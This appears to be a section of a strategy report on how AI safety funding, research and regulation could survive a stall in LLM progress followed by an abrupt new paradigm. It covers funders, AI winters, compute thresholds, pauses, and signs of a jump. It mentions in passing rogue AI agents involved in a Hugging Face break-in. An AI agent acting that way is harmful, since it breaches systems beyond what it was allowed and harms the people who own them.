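*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. An earlier count for 2022 came to 400 altogether. Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010 and non-technical staff by roughly 30%. The 2025 analysis covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers. At the three main machine-learning conferences, about 8% of the papers accepted so far in 2026 concern safety, up from 0.3% in 2019, and most of them have no visible link to a dedicated safety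 group or funder. Very little of this growth has gone into preparing for other paradigms. The list of technical groups has one entry for brain-like AGI, and Byrnes is its only member.

Funding is growing faster than staff. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives figures, many of them best guesses, for the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
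|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
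| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The investor Jaan Tallinn |

With the smaller funders, the total rises from about $550 million to $1.8 billion, although some grants are counted twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. Its own donor base is also broadening. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from donors other than its main one more than doubled in 2025. But more donors don't necessarily mean more varied sources of wealth, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives.

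### Why several supports could fail together

In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warned that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. His examples were Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which seemed to still own shares in Meta, and donors with stakes in Anthropic. He thought a crash might halve donors' capital, since their other investments would probably fall at the same time.

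The dependence has grown since then. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumes that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for charity and give away 10% a year, and depends on both companies listing their shares. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, already relies largely on a $36.6 million Coefficient grant.

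A crash would hurt company safety teams by reducing their employers' revenue. These teams are already small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the safety staff at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company that has to cut costs could easily decide that models need less safety research once they stop improving.

The field would also lose credibility. Todd expected critics to describe people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for another bubble, and he thought new policy would be harder to pass for some years. Budget cuts and hostile coverage would hurt morale, and low morale tends to produce quarrels that attract more hostile coverage.

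Todd's one consolation was that the money would shrink just as the danger moved further away. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the opposite worry, that donors who own AI shares will be richest if AGI goes smoothly and poorest if it goes badly. It also gives the obvious reply, that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had proved less powerful than expected. That reply is right in most stalls. But if a new paradigm ends the stall abruptly, the earlier fall in share prices does not mean the danger was further away, and the field will have shrunk during the only years in which it could prepare.

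The current boom provides a cushion, because if giving halved from its expected 2026 level, about $900 million would remain, well above the 2025 total. Organisations would be in trouble only if they had already committed to spending at the 2026 rate.

### What happened in the AI winters

AI research itself has been through lean periods, known as AI winters, usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes the first in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Funders did become stricter. In 1973, the Lighthill report attacked Britain's main AI laboratory, and the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from paying for work without a direct military use. But membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. The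 cuts fell on a few famous laboratories that had relied on ARPA, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

Joining a society costs little, so the membership figures measure interest and can't show how many researchers kept their jobs. But they are some evidence that a missed forecast isn't enough to ruin a field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". People kept joining even though that looked very doubtful by the mid-1970s.

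The second AI winter was a real downturn. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules from human specialists, and governments spent heavily for fear of falling behind Japan. The programs needed constant upkeep. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, and few other firms could afford that. The Pentagon gave up its flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM.

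He found no sign that established AI professors left for other subjects or that AI courses disappeared. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In a similar slump in alignment research, senior researchers with permanent posts would probably stay, while the younger researchers who should be in their prime ten years later would leave.

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, survived this period largely outside the leading AI departments, which had dropped them from their textbooks. Researchers in psychology and engineering kept working on them, often under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". Bell Labs used them to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using them to process cheques. In 2004 a Canadian research institute started a programme for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and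 their collaborators, which cost about $10 million over ten years (CIFAR, 2024). Haigh reports that an industry consortium had given more than $500 million to Cyc, an attempt to write down common knowledge as rules, and that Cyc never achieved what its founder hoped.

Neural network research survived its stall on little money, which is encouraging, but we remember the case because the idea later succeeded. Artificial life, which simulated evolving populations of programs, also attracted devoted researchers in the 1990s, but it faded as a field. Neural networks had the further advantage of a commercial use, reading cheques. Alignment research for an unknown paradigm has no such use, so it needs funders who don't expect a commercial return.

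### Coronavirus research after SARS

Vaccine research offers a closer parallel, because its value also depends on a danger that may not come back. SARS killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared, and much of the interest in funding coronavirus research disappeared with it. A team in Texas developed a SARS vaccine but in 2016 could not find the money to test it on people.

Other work continued, helped by the arrival of MERS, a related disease, in 2012. In 2017 American researchers reported that two small changes to the MERS virus's spike protein held it in the shape a vaccine needs to show the immune system. Some of these researchers had already solved a similar problem for RSV, a respiratory virus from a different family. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, Moderna and its government partners settled within days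 on a vaccine design that used the same two changes. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. Pfizer's vaccine also used the two changes.

A small group had already finished one of the steps that must be done in sequence, so nobody had to wait for it in 2020. This is the best historical argument for paying for serial work during a quiet period. The researchers' skill in stabilising a protein also proved useful beyond the virus they had learned it on.

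The coronavirus case is easier than the AI one in two ways. First, the virus that causes covid-19 is a close relative of the one that causes SARS, whereas a new AI paradigm may have little in common with LLMs. Second, governments spent billions on vaccines almost as soon as people were dying, but AI that arrives abruptly might leave no time for a similar response.

### The cost of losing half the field

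Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers grows by 15% a year. After ten years it has

1,000 × 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4,050 researchers

If a crash halves the field at the end of the third year, it falls from about 1,520 to 760. Seven more years of 15% growth bring it to about 2,020. A field growing at that rate takes five years to double, so the crash undoes five years of growth.

The field ends at half its potential size whether the crash comes in year three or year nine, but an earlier crash means much less work gets done over the decade. Of the 23,300 years of work researchers would otherwise have done, the field loses about 10,400 if the crash comes in year three and about 3,800 if it comes in year nine.

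Funders could try to make up for a crash by recruiting faster or by keeping people. If they raised growth to 20% a year for the whole decade and the field still halved, it would end with about 3,100 researchers. If growth stayed at 15% but only a quarter of the field left instead of half, it would end with about 3,030. Keeping that extra quarter, 380 people, would therefore add almost as many researchers by the end of the decade as five extra points of growth every year. Assuming salary and overheads of $200,000 each, keeping them would cost $76 million a year. Three years of that would be about 13% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

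The model assumes that growth continues from whatever base remains. If former researchers came back when money returned, the field would recover faster and retention would matter less. Some surely would, but those who had spent five years building products would have other careers, and nobody would have trained students in the meantime.

### Slow projects and the question of growth

If progress is smooth and AGI is expected soon, projects that pay off within a year or two look best. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists activities that take longer: founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a major career change, rising through a large institution, and training promising students. He has seen several of these work. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their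 income, now has more than 10,000 members. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect and keeps 80% of its value despite the risk that AI comes first. This report uses an estimate of a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, so the book would keep only 45% of its value and would have to be about 2.2 times as good as a quick project to be worth choosing. Many PhDs and new research groups could be that much better, particularly if they also produce useful results along the way, which would help if AGI comes early.

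People have long argued about whether the field should put growth ahead of research. In January 2026 an editor at the Effective Altruism Forum republished Ord's 2014 essay on timing and asked readers whether the previous decade should have had more community growth at the expense of research. One reader was reluctant to criticise a marked success, but thought the community still lacked the talent and influence needed to address its problems, and that people had repeatedly put less energy into its best means of growing. Another pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which persuades students at Harvard and elsewhere to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said she based her answer mostly on her sense that people who expect AI soon dominate the discussion too much.

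Three comments from committed members are weak evidence, and a larger movement would also have had more to lose in a crash. Ord had warned in his essay that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and he counted reducing the risk of collapse among the most valuable early work. The arithmetic above supports that part of his advice most strongly.

### Money that outlasts a crash

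Yearly grants work well when AI progresses smoothly, because priorities change with each generation of models and a funder can drop a project that the latest one has made pointless. During a stall, yearly grants mean that any group could lose its funding if its donors have one bad year.

A permanent endowment removes that risk but is expensive. If it pays out 4% a year after inflation, one post at $200,000 a year needs $5 million. Guaranteeing the same post for ten years needs only about $1.6 million at the same return, because the fund can spend its capital. With $500 million, donors could endow 100 posts permanently or fund about 300 for ten years. The ten-year posts are the better purchase, since nobody needs alignment researchers to be funded for centuries and few research agendas deserve that much trust. Funders could still require a review halfway through and give the money to someone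 else if the work had made no progress.

The guarantee is worth little if the fund holds AI shares, but donors preparing for early AI have a reason to hold them. Todd estimates that if transformative AI arrives, donors who own no AI shares will have given up more than 95% of the returns they could have made. Greg Colbourn, a commenter, wants safety donors to sell anyway, because owning shares in AI companies gives them a reason not to want those companies stopped. Another commenter suggests investments that rise when AI shares fall, so that donors would have more money for the longer wait. A donor who accepts the conflict of interest can keep the money for early AI in AI shares and put the money that guarantees ten-year posts into a stable investment, such as inflation-linked government bonds.

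Donors who plan to give away shares could also do so before a crash. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument that donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares could not be clawed back the way grants from FTX's charitable fund were. Giving early protects a charity from a crash only once it has received and sold the shares.

### Where researchers should work

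Speed has drawn alignment research away from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, as saying that his field won't wait three months for a conference because three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Companies and independent institutes are both good places to work while LLMs are improving every few months. Companies have the models and the computing power, and independent institutes let researchers move quickly without working for a company.

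During a plateau, speed matters much less. A university that needs six years to train a researcher no longer falls six model generations behind in that time, and experiments on a new learning method might need only a few chips. Professors with permanent posts kept them through the last AI winter. Universities also have public trust and outside reviewers, which a small community of friends and colleagues struggles to provide. But American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment, so a professor's students would still depend on donors. The ten-year money would therefore do the most good in junior posts attached to senior ones that are already secure.

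Companies are riskier employers in a stall even if they survive it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company reviewed papers mostly for how they would look, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Independent institutes are freer, but many have the same few donors. Some institutes should continue through the stall, because universities could not respond within weeks to a jump in AI capabilities.

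Researchers benefit from broad training wherever they work. Someone who knows only how to find weaknesses in the latest chatbot will struggle if chatbots stop being the problem. Experimental design, statistics, computer security and neuroscience should be useful under many paradigms, and they also help a researcher earn a living when research funding is scarce. After the expert-systems bust, companies kept using the same basic idea under the name "business logic". The neural-network specialists Haigh knew as a student in Manchester came from physics and electrical engineering.

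### Warnings that survive a missed date

Advocates lose credibility mainly when listeners remember a date. Ord observes that when academics name a year, they mean it as a median, while most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people understood *AI 2027* as a prediction rather than one illustrative scenario. In the current boom, advocates can attract attention and money by naming a near date, but those statements would embarrass them most if progress stalled.

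Advocates would be safer saying that there is roughly an even chance of AGI by the end of 2031, and that if progress stalls first, another method could still arrive with little notice. A warning that fits every outcome deserves little respect, so they should also say what would make them less worried, such as ten years of well-funded search in which no new learning method improved faster than LLMs had. Todd advises going on record that a crash is possible and not making the case for safety depend on the next model. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, set a precedent in 1984, at the height of the boom, when he told the main American AI conference that inflated expectations might end in disaster within five years.

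### A field in China

Slumps don't reach every country at once. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field was shrinking in America. If an American stock market crash or a backlash against American forecasters hit the groups in California and London, researchers in a country with different funders and a different public debate could keep working.

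China is the obvious place to build such a base. Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls may have backfired by pushing China to develop its own chip industry, and that other companies may be in the lead. A longer wait makes it less safe to assume that the people who need alignment research will read it in English or know anyone in San Francisco. The 2025 headcount lists five groups in China totaling about 45 people, or 4% of the total. A commenter pointed out that it omits many others, including some that describe their work as AI safety, so part of the gap comes from Western ignorance of Chinese groups.

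American donors may be unable or unwilling to pay for posts at Chinese universities, and the universities may not want the money. Translated textbooks, shared test problems and jointly supervised students cost less and raise fewer objections. These contacts take years to form and are hard to start in a crisis. A planner who expected smooth progress and AGI soon would concentrate on the few Chinese companies near the frontier. If AGI arrives late, starting with students makes more sense, because some of them will be running laboratories by the time a new paradigm appears.

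## Writing policy that still works after a stall

Governments have written their first laws on advanced AI with LLMs in mind, and those laws may still be in force when a different kind of AI appears. If progress stalls in 2029 and a new paradigm arrives in 2038, regulators will probably have to regulate it with the powers legislators gave them in the 2020s.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

A planner can test any rule by asking what triggers it, whether a new paradigm would trigger it, whether anyone would still enforce it after ten years of little progress, and how fast regulators could change it.

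The dispute about computing needs provides two concrete examples for the second question. In Byrnes's case, a small team trains a human-level system with about 2 × 10²² operations on ten data-centre chips and never releases it. In Greenblatt's case, a large company spends $200 million on a less efficient system that takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A rule that covers only Greenblatt's system is still worth having. A rule that covers neither may be good for LLMs, but it won't affect the kind of AI that succeeds them.

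The fourth question is whether people can notice the problem, change the rule and put the change into effect within a warning period of two years at most. New institutions usually take longer to set up. California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the full registry doesn't have to operate until January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

### Thresholds on training compute

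The best-known rules depend on how many operations were used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

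A method that needed a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation model would use 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold. Byrnes's system would use 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. Legislators can't realistically lower the thresholds that far, because 10²² operations cost roughly $7,000 at 2025 prices and a threshold at that level would cover many student projects.

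Greenblatt's system would exceed both thresholds, but later versions might not. If the compute it needs halves every eight months, later versions would fall below California's threshold after about 13 months and below the EU's after a little over three years. At the much faster rates in MIRI's estimate, they would fall below California's in three to five months.

The thresholds already miss some important LLMs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended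 a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests the gap is often less than tenfold.

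A long stall would create another problem, because a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to reach every year. A run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $67 million in 2025. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, the same run will cost about $1.2 million in 2035. Many ordinary companies would then cross the threshold with LLMs no better than those of the plateau, and they would have good reason to ask legislators to raise it. Legislators might agree just before a new method arrived that needed far less compute. California's revenue test would exempt most of those companies from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a start-up with a new paradigm and no sales.

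The EU law is more flexible. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for an extension. California's technology department will recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them.

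However, the EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude models that developers use only for research before release. Byrnes expects superintelligence before anyone releases a model built on the new paradigm, so the Commission's extra powers might never apply to such models. California's law does cover risks from a developer's internal use, but only for models above its compute threshold.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

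In November, Pachocki proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well an LLM predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better prediction. Companies would agree on a series of loss limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers pretraining loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

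Pretraining loss is already an incomplete guide to what LLMs can do. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which would be counterproductive for a planner who fears a reward-driven paradigm. The limit also wouldn't cover a system that never learned to predict text, because it would have no pretraining loss.

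Rules based on what a system can do work better across paradigms. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a certain precaution if its system has a certain dangerous ability. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pointed out that such commitments suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress, because the precaution isn't required until a system has the ability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. But if-then commitments rely on accurate tests, and Kinniment and colleagues found that these are getting harder to make even for LLMs. If a system keeps learning, its test results could also soon be out of date.

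Regulators could also monitor efficiency. A developer might have to file a confidential report whenever a system matched an existing result with a hundredth of the compute the best published method needed. This could detect a new paradigm during small experiments, when its abilities still looked unimpressive. The right threshold is hard to choose. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, ordinary progress brings a hundredfold gain in about four and a half years. At the fastest rate in MIRI's estimate, it takes just over a year, so regulators would have to keep updating the comparison. They would also depend on small laboratories to run the test and report honestly.

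### Triggers based on research spending and harm

Other proposals limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours such limits and uses a model from Greenblatt to explain progress in AI software:

rate of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If the company's labour and total compute stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that its progress would slow to 58% of the earlier rate. In a paradigm whose experiments need few chips, the formula's exponent on compute might be as low as 0.05, and the same cut would then slow progress only to 94% of the earlier rate.

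Small projects would also be hard to detect. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every workload, and they argue that careful auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the world total equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by then or soon afterwards. Six per cent of OpenAI's share would be at least 120,000 chips, far more than the ten that Byrnes's team needs.

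Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This keeps the rule simple and is sensible for slowing LLMs, but it exempts the experiments most likely to produce a successor to LLMs that needs little compute. Companies could still describe those experiments in their logs without counting the compute towards a limit. Anthropic plans to go further and give outside evaluators access to its internal processes, systems and data, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators with this access might notice an unfamiliar method even if it crossed no numerical threshold.

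Rules can also use harm as the trigger. Anthropic's draft federal bill would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a trigger doesn't depend on how the system learns, but someone has to recognise the threat in time. Requiring reports of smaller incidents gives better warning, provided the requirement covers every AI system. California's covers only models above its compute threshold, so it misses incidents involving models below it.

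| Trigger | Byrnes's case: ten chips, no release | Greenblatt's case: $200 million, large company | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes, at first | Covers many ordinary LLMs; pressure to raise it |
| Pretraining loss | No | Only if the system learns to predict text | Of little use if progress comes from elsewhere |
| Dangerous abilities | Only if somebody tests for them | Yes, if the tests still work | Tests need constant renewal |
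| Compute efficiency | Yes, if the developer reports it | Perhaps not, since the first version is wasteful | Comparison needs regular updates |
| Research compute | No | Yes | Auditors still have work at LLM companies |
| Incident reports | Perhaps only after serious harm | Perhaps, from early prototypes | Still in use, because LLMs still cause incidents |

Incident reporting does best in the last column. An office that handles LLM incidents every week during a stall will keep its staff, budget and contacts in companies, while one whose only job is to wait for superintelligence will struggle to justify itself after three or four years.

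### Tens of thousands of builders

Byrnes doubts that any of this would help much against tens of thousands of possible builders. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says governments would gain only a little from knowing where every large data centre is and what code it runs. He thinks a rule against playing with small models and publishing the results is so unlikely that discussing it wastes time. Campaigns against LLMs may even help the researchers who want to replace them.

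Greenblatt's estimate supports the most direct reply. If the first working version uses compute wastefully, its builders will probably be large companies that regulators already know. Those companies could also be first in a paradigm that needs less compute, because they can hire the people who invent it. But Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together use less than half of the world's AI compute. A rule that bound only those five would leave out many potential builders, even if the first version is wasteful.

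Byrnes's large number also applies only after the method is known. Before then, perhaps a few dozen groups would be close to finding it. Without a new law, public funders could require a review before a grant holder published a learning method that passed the efficiency test. This would miss privately funded groups and most foreign ones, but it would cost little.

Requiring a licence for every small experiment would be much worse. If one project in 10,000 were dangerous and reviewers judged 95% of projects correctly, they would flag about 500 harmless projects for every dangerous one. Researchers would soon treat the licence as a formality, or move abroad.

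If progress is smooth, requiring companies to publish how they train their models helps outsiders check the models, and few outsiders have the chips to copy them. If the next paradigm needs little compute, publication could enable most of the tens of thousands of builders. Byrnes thinks a ban on closed-source AI would make the takeoff even sharper. Companies should therefore report new training methods to a regulator that can keep them confidential, while incidents and test results can usually be public.

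Advocates can avoid helping the wrong researchers by asking for limits on any AI with dangerous abilities, however it was built. A developer who dislikes LLMs can't easily claim to be on the same side as such a campaign. Byrnes supports educating the public about AI risk without centring on LLMs, and he expects this to delay AGI slightly.

### Pauses and the power to halt

Some people want to stop the race before anyone finds a new paradigm. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, have called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. MIRI has also proposed that governments first build the capacity to halt development quickly if they decide to, including ways to locate AI chips and monitor their use.

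This capacity would help in Greenblatt's case even if nobody knew what the dangerous paradigm would look like, since a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs a large data centre whatever the method. It would do little about ten chips among the equivalent of 20 million. Governments would then need the ban on algorithm research, which is the hardest part to enforce. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a MIRI study, estimates the compute that researchers used to develop techniques found in leading open models. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in transformers, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and California's threshold is 160,000 times higher than that.

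A limit on compute could still slow progress if new ideas help only in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. Better algorithms enabled much of that reduction, but the most effective ones worked best at scale. If the next paradigm does as well, a halt on large runs would delay it too.

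Kaplan's disclosure has also weakened the case for a long pause on LLMs. *Plan A*, a proposed international framework, would require companies to publish improved algorithms while inspectors monitored every computing cluster big enough to use them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough or may soon be. One reader concluded that covert projects would be easier than *Plan A* assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the danger depends on how much compute the worst abilities require.

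A pause would also add to the overhang. Including chip production in the pause would avoid part of this, but it would not stop researchers from switching to other approaches. Suppose 20,000 people develop LLMs and 500 look for alternatives. If a pause led just 5% of the first group to join the second, three times as many people would be searching for a new paradigm. A pause that covered only LLMs could therefore bring the dangerous system closer.

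Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would put the delay near the end of development. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it goes well. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. When people can reduce the risk by waiting, the best plan in many versions of his model is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

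A simplified version of his model shows how this applies to an unknown paradigm. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 18%. Suppose a year of safety work on a known system would lower it to 16%, a gain of four points. If people did that work on LLMs instead and only 35% of its value carried over, the gain would be 1.4 points, less than the roughly two points needed to justify the delay. On these numbers, a pause makes sense only after the new paradigm is known.

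People who also count future generations would accept much longer delays, because they count far more lives lost to extinction than Bostrom does. His plan is also hard to carry out in a late jump, because developers may not know they are near the end of development, and a pause that binds one company does little if others have the same method. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A planner who agrees with his timing still needs the capacity to halt that MIRI wants, and governments would have to build it during the quiet years.

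### Passing laws while people are paying attention

Legislators risk locking in the wrong rules if they act now and leaving people unprotected if they wait, which Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They present SB 53 as a partial solution because it makes companies disclose information that later laws can use. This works well when progress is smooth, because each year's evidence is relevant to the next year's models. During a stall, evidence would keep coming, but almost all of it would be about LLMs.

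The choice depends on how likely a law is to cover the right systems and how likely it is to be in force when they arrive. As an illustration, suppose a law with fixed definitions, passed today, has a 20% chance of covering the new paradigm and a 60% chance of still being enforced when it arrives. The law then has a 12% chance of working. A law written after the first clear sign might have an 80% chance of covering the right systems but only a 10% chance of taking effect in time, which gives 8%. If legislators instead create the regulator now and let it change the definitions, the chance of coverage might be 50%, which gives 30% with the same 60% chance of enforcement. Waiting does slightly better than this only if the warning is long enough to raise the chance of taking effect in time from 10% to about 40%.

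A regulator with that much freedom could overreach, or the industry could capture it. Legislators can limit the danger by letting the regulator demand information on its own authority but requiring approval from a court or a vote before it stops a project for more than a few weeks. They should also avoid automatic expiry dates. A law passed in 2027 with a five-year limit would lapse in 2032, when a stall might make renewal look pointless. A compulsory review every two years, with the law staying in force unless legislators repeal it, would serve the same purpose with less risk. The regulator's budget shouldn't depend on fees from AI companies, because a crash in the industry would then cut the budget too.

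California may soon show how easily a legislature can build on an early law. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, just over a year after SB 53 passed. But AI was improving fast and constantly in the news at the time, so this is weak evidence about what the same legislature would do in the eighth year of a plateau.

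| | Smooth progress | Stall, then a possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the law covers | Those above a compute threshold | The same, plus any system the regulator designates, released or not |
| What developers disclose | Training methods and test results, mostly in public | Test results in public; new training methods in confidence |
| How definitions change | Legislators update them as evidence arrives | The regulator updates them within months |
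| Research on new methods | Little special treatment | Efficiency reports and publication review for grant holders |
| Deliberate delay | Slow the leading companies when tests show danger | Build the capacity to halt now; use it when the new method is known |

Most of the measures in the right-hand column would also be useful if LLMs lead to AGI. The main exception is confidentiality, which makes it harder for outsiders to check companies. A planner who gives the late jump a 2% chance shouldn't give up much public scrutiny of LLMs to prepare for it, and could limit confidentiality to methods that pass the efficiency test.

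Powers that nobody has used for ten years may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an outdated contact list or officials who don't know the powers exist. Regular exercises would reveal some of these faults. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, already runs simulations of AGI crises in which participants debate the options and recommend a course to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. An exercise for a late jump could start with an efficiency report from a laboratory unknown to the participants, and test whether any of them had the legal power to visit it.

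## Recognising the jump and using the first months

Officials with the power to visit an unknown laboratory still have to know when to do so. If progress is smooth, people can partly anticipate each LLM from the one before, but they may have almost no warning of a jump made by an obscure project during a plateau. Funders, companies and governments therefore have to decide beforehand what to watch and how to respond.

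### Five signs

Byrnes's account of the next paradigm suggests several things to watch. The dates and error rates in the table are judgements, because nobody has seen such a jump.

| Sign | When it might show, before superintelligence | How often it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from far less data | One to three years, in toy experiments | Often; many small gains vanish in larger tests |
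| Small systems that keep learning | Six months to two years | Sometimes; stored notes can pass for learning |
| Gains on tasks where LLMs had stopped improving | Weeks to a year | Seldom, if one system improves on unrelated tasks |
| Researchers and money moving to non-LLM laboratories | Years, or never | Very often; any plateau would cause it |
| Sudden secrecy | Weeks to months | Often; companies have commercial secrets |

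People watching for the jump could test a claim that a new method learns efficiently by training it and a transformer at several sizes and plotting both results against compute. *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 paper in which the curves for transformers and LSTMs, an older design, differ. If the new method improves faster with compute than the transformer, it deserves attention even if it is still worse at every size tested. One good result on a small dataset deserves much less attention, because the inventors may have built knowledge of the task into the program.

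Systems that keep learning might appear first in robotics, where Byrnes thinks an early version could already be making money. Observers could give such a robot an unfamiliar tool and time how long it takes to learn to use it competently. They should also delete any notes it has written for itself, since an LLM with good notes can look like a fast learner.

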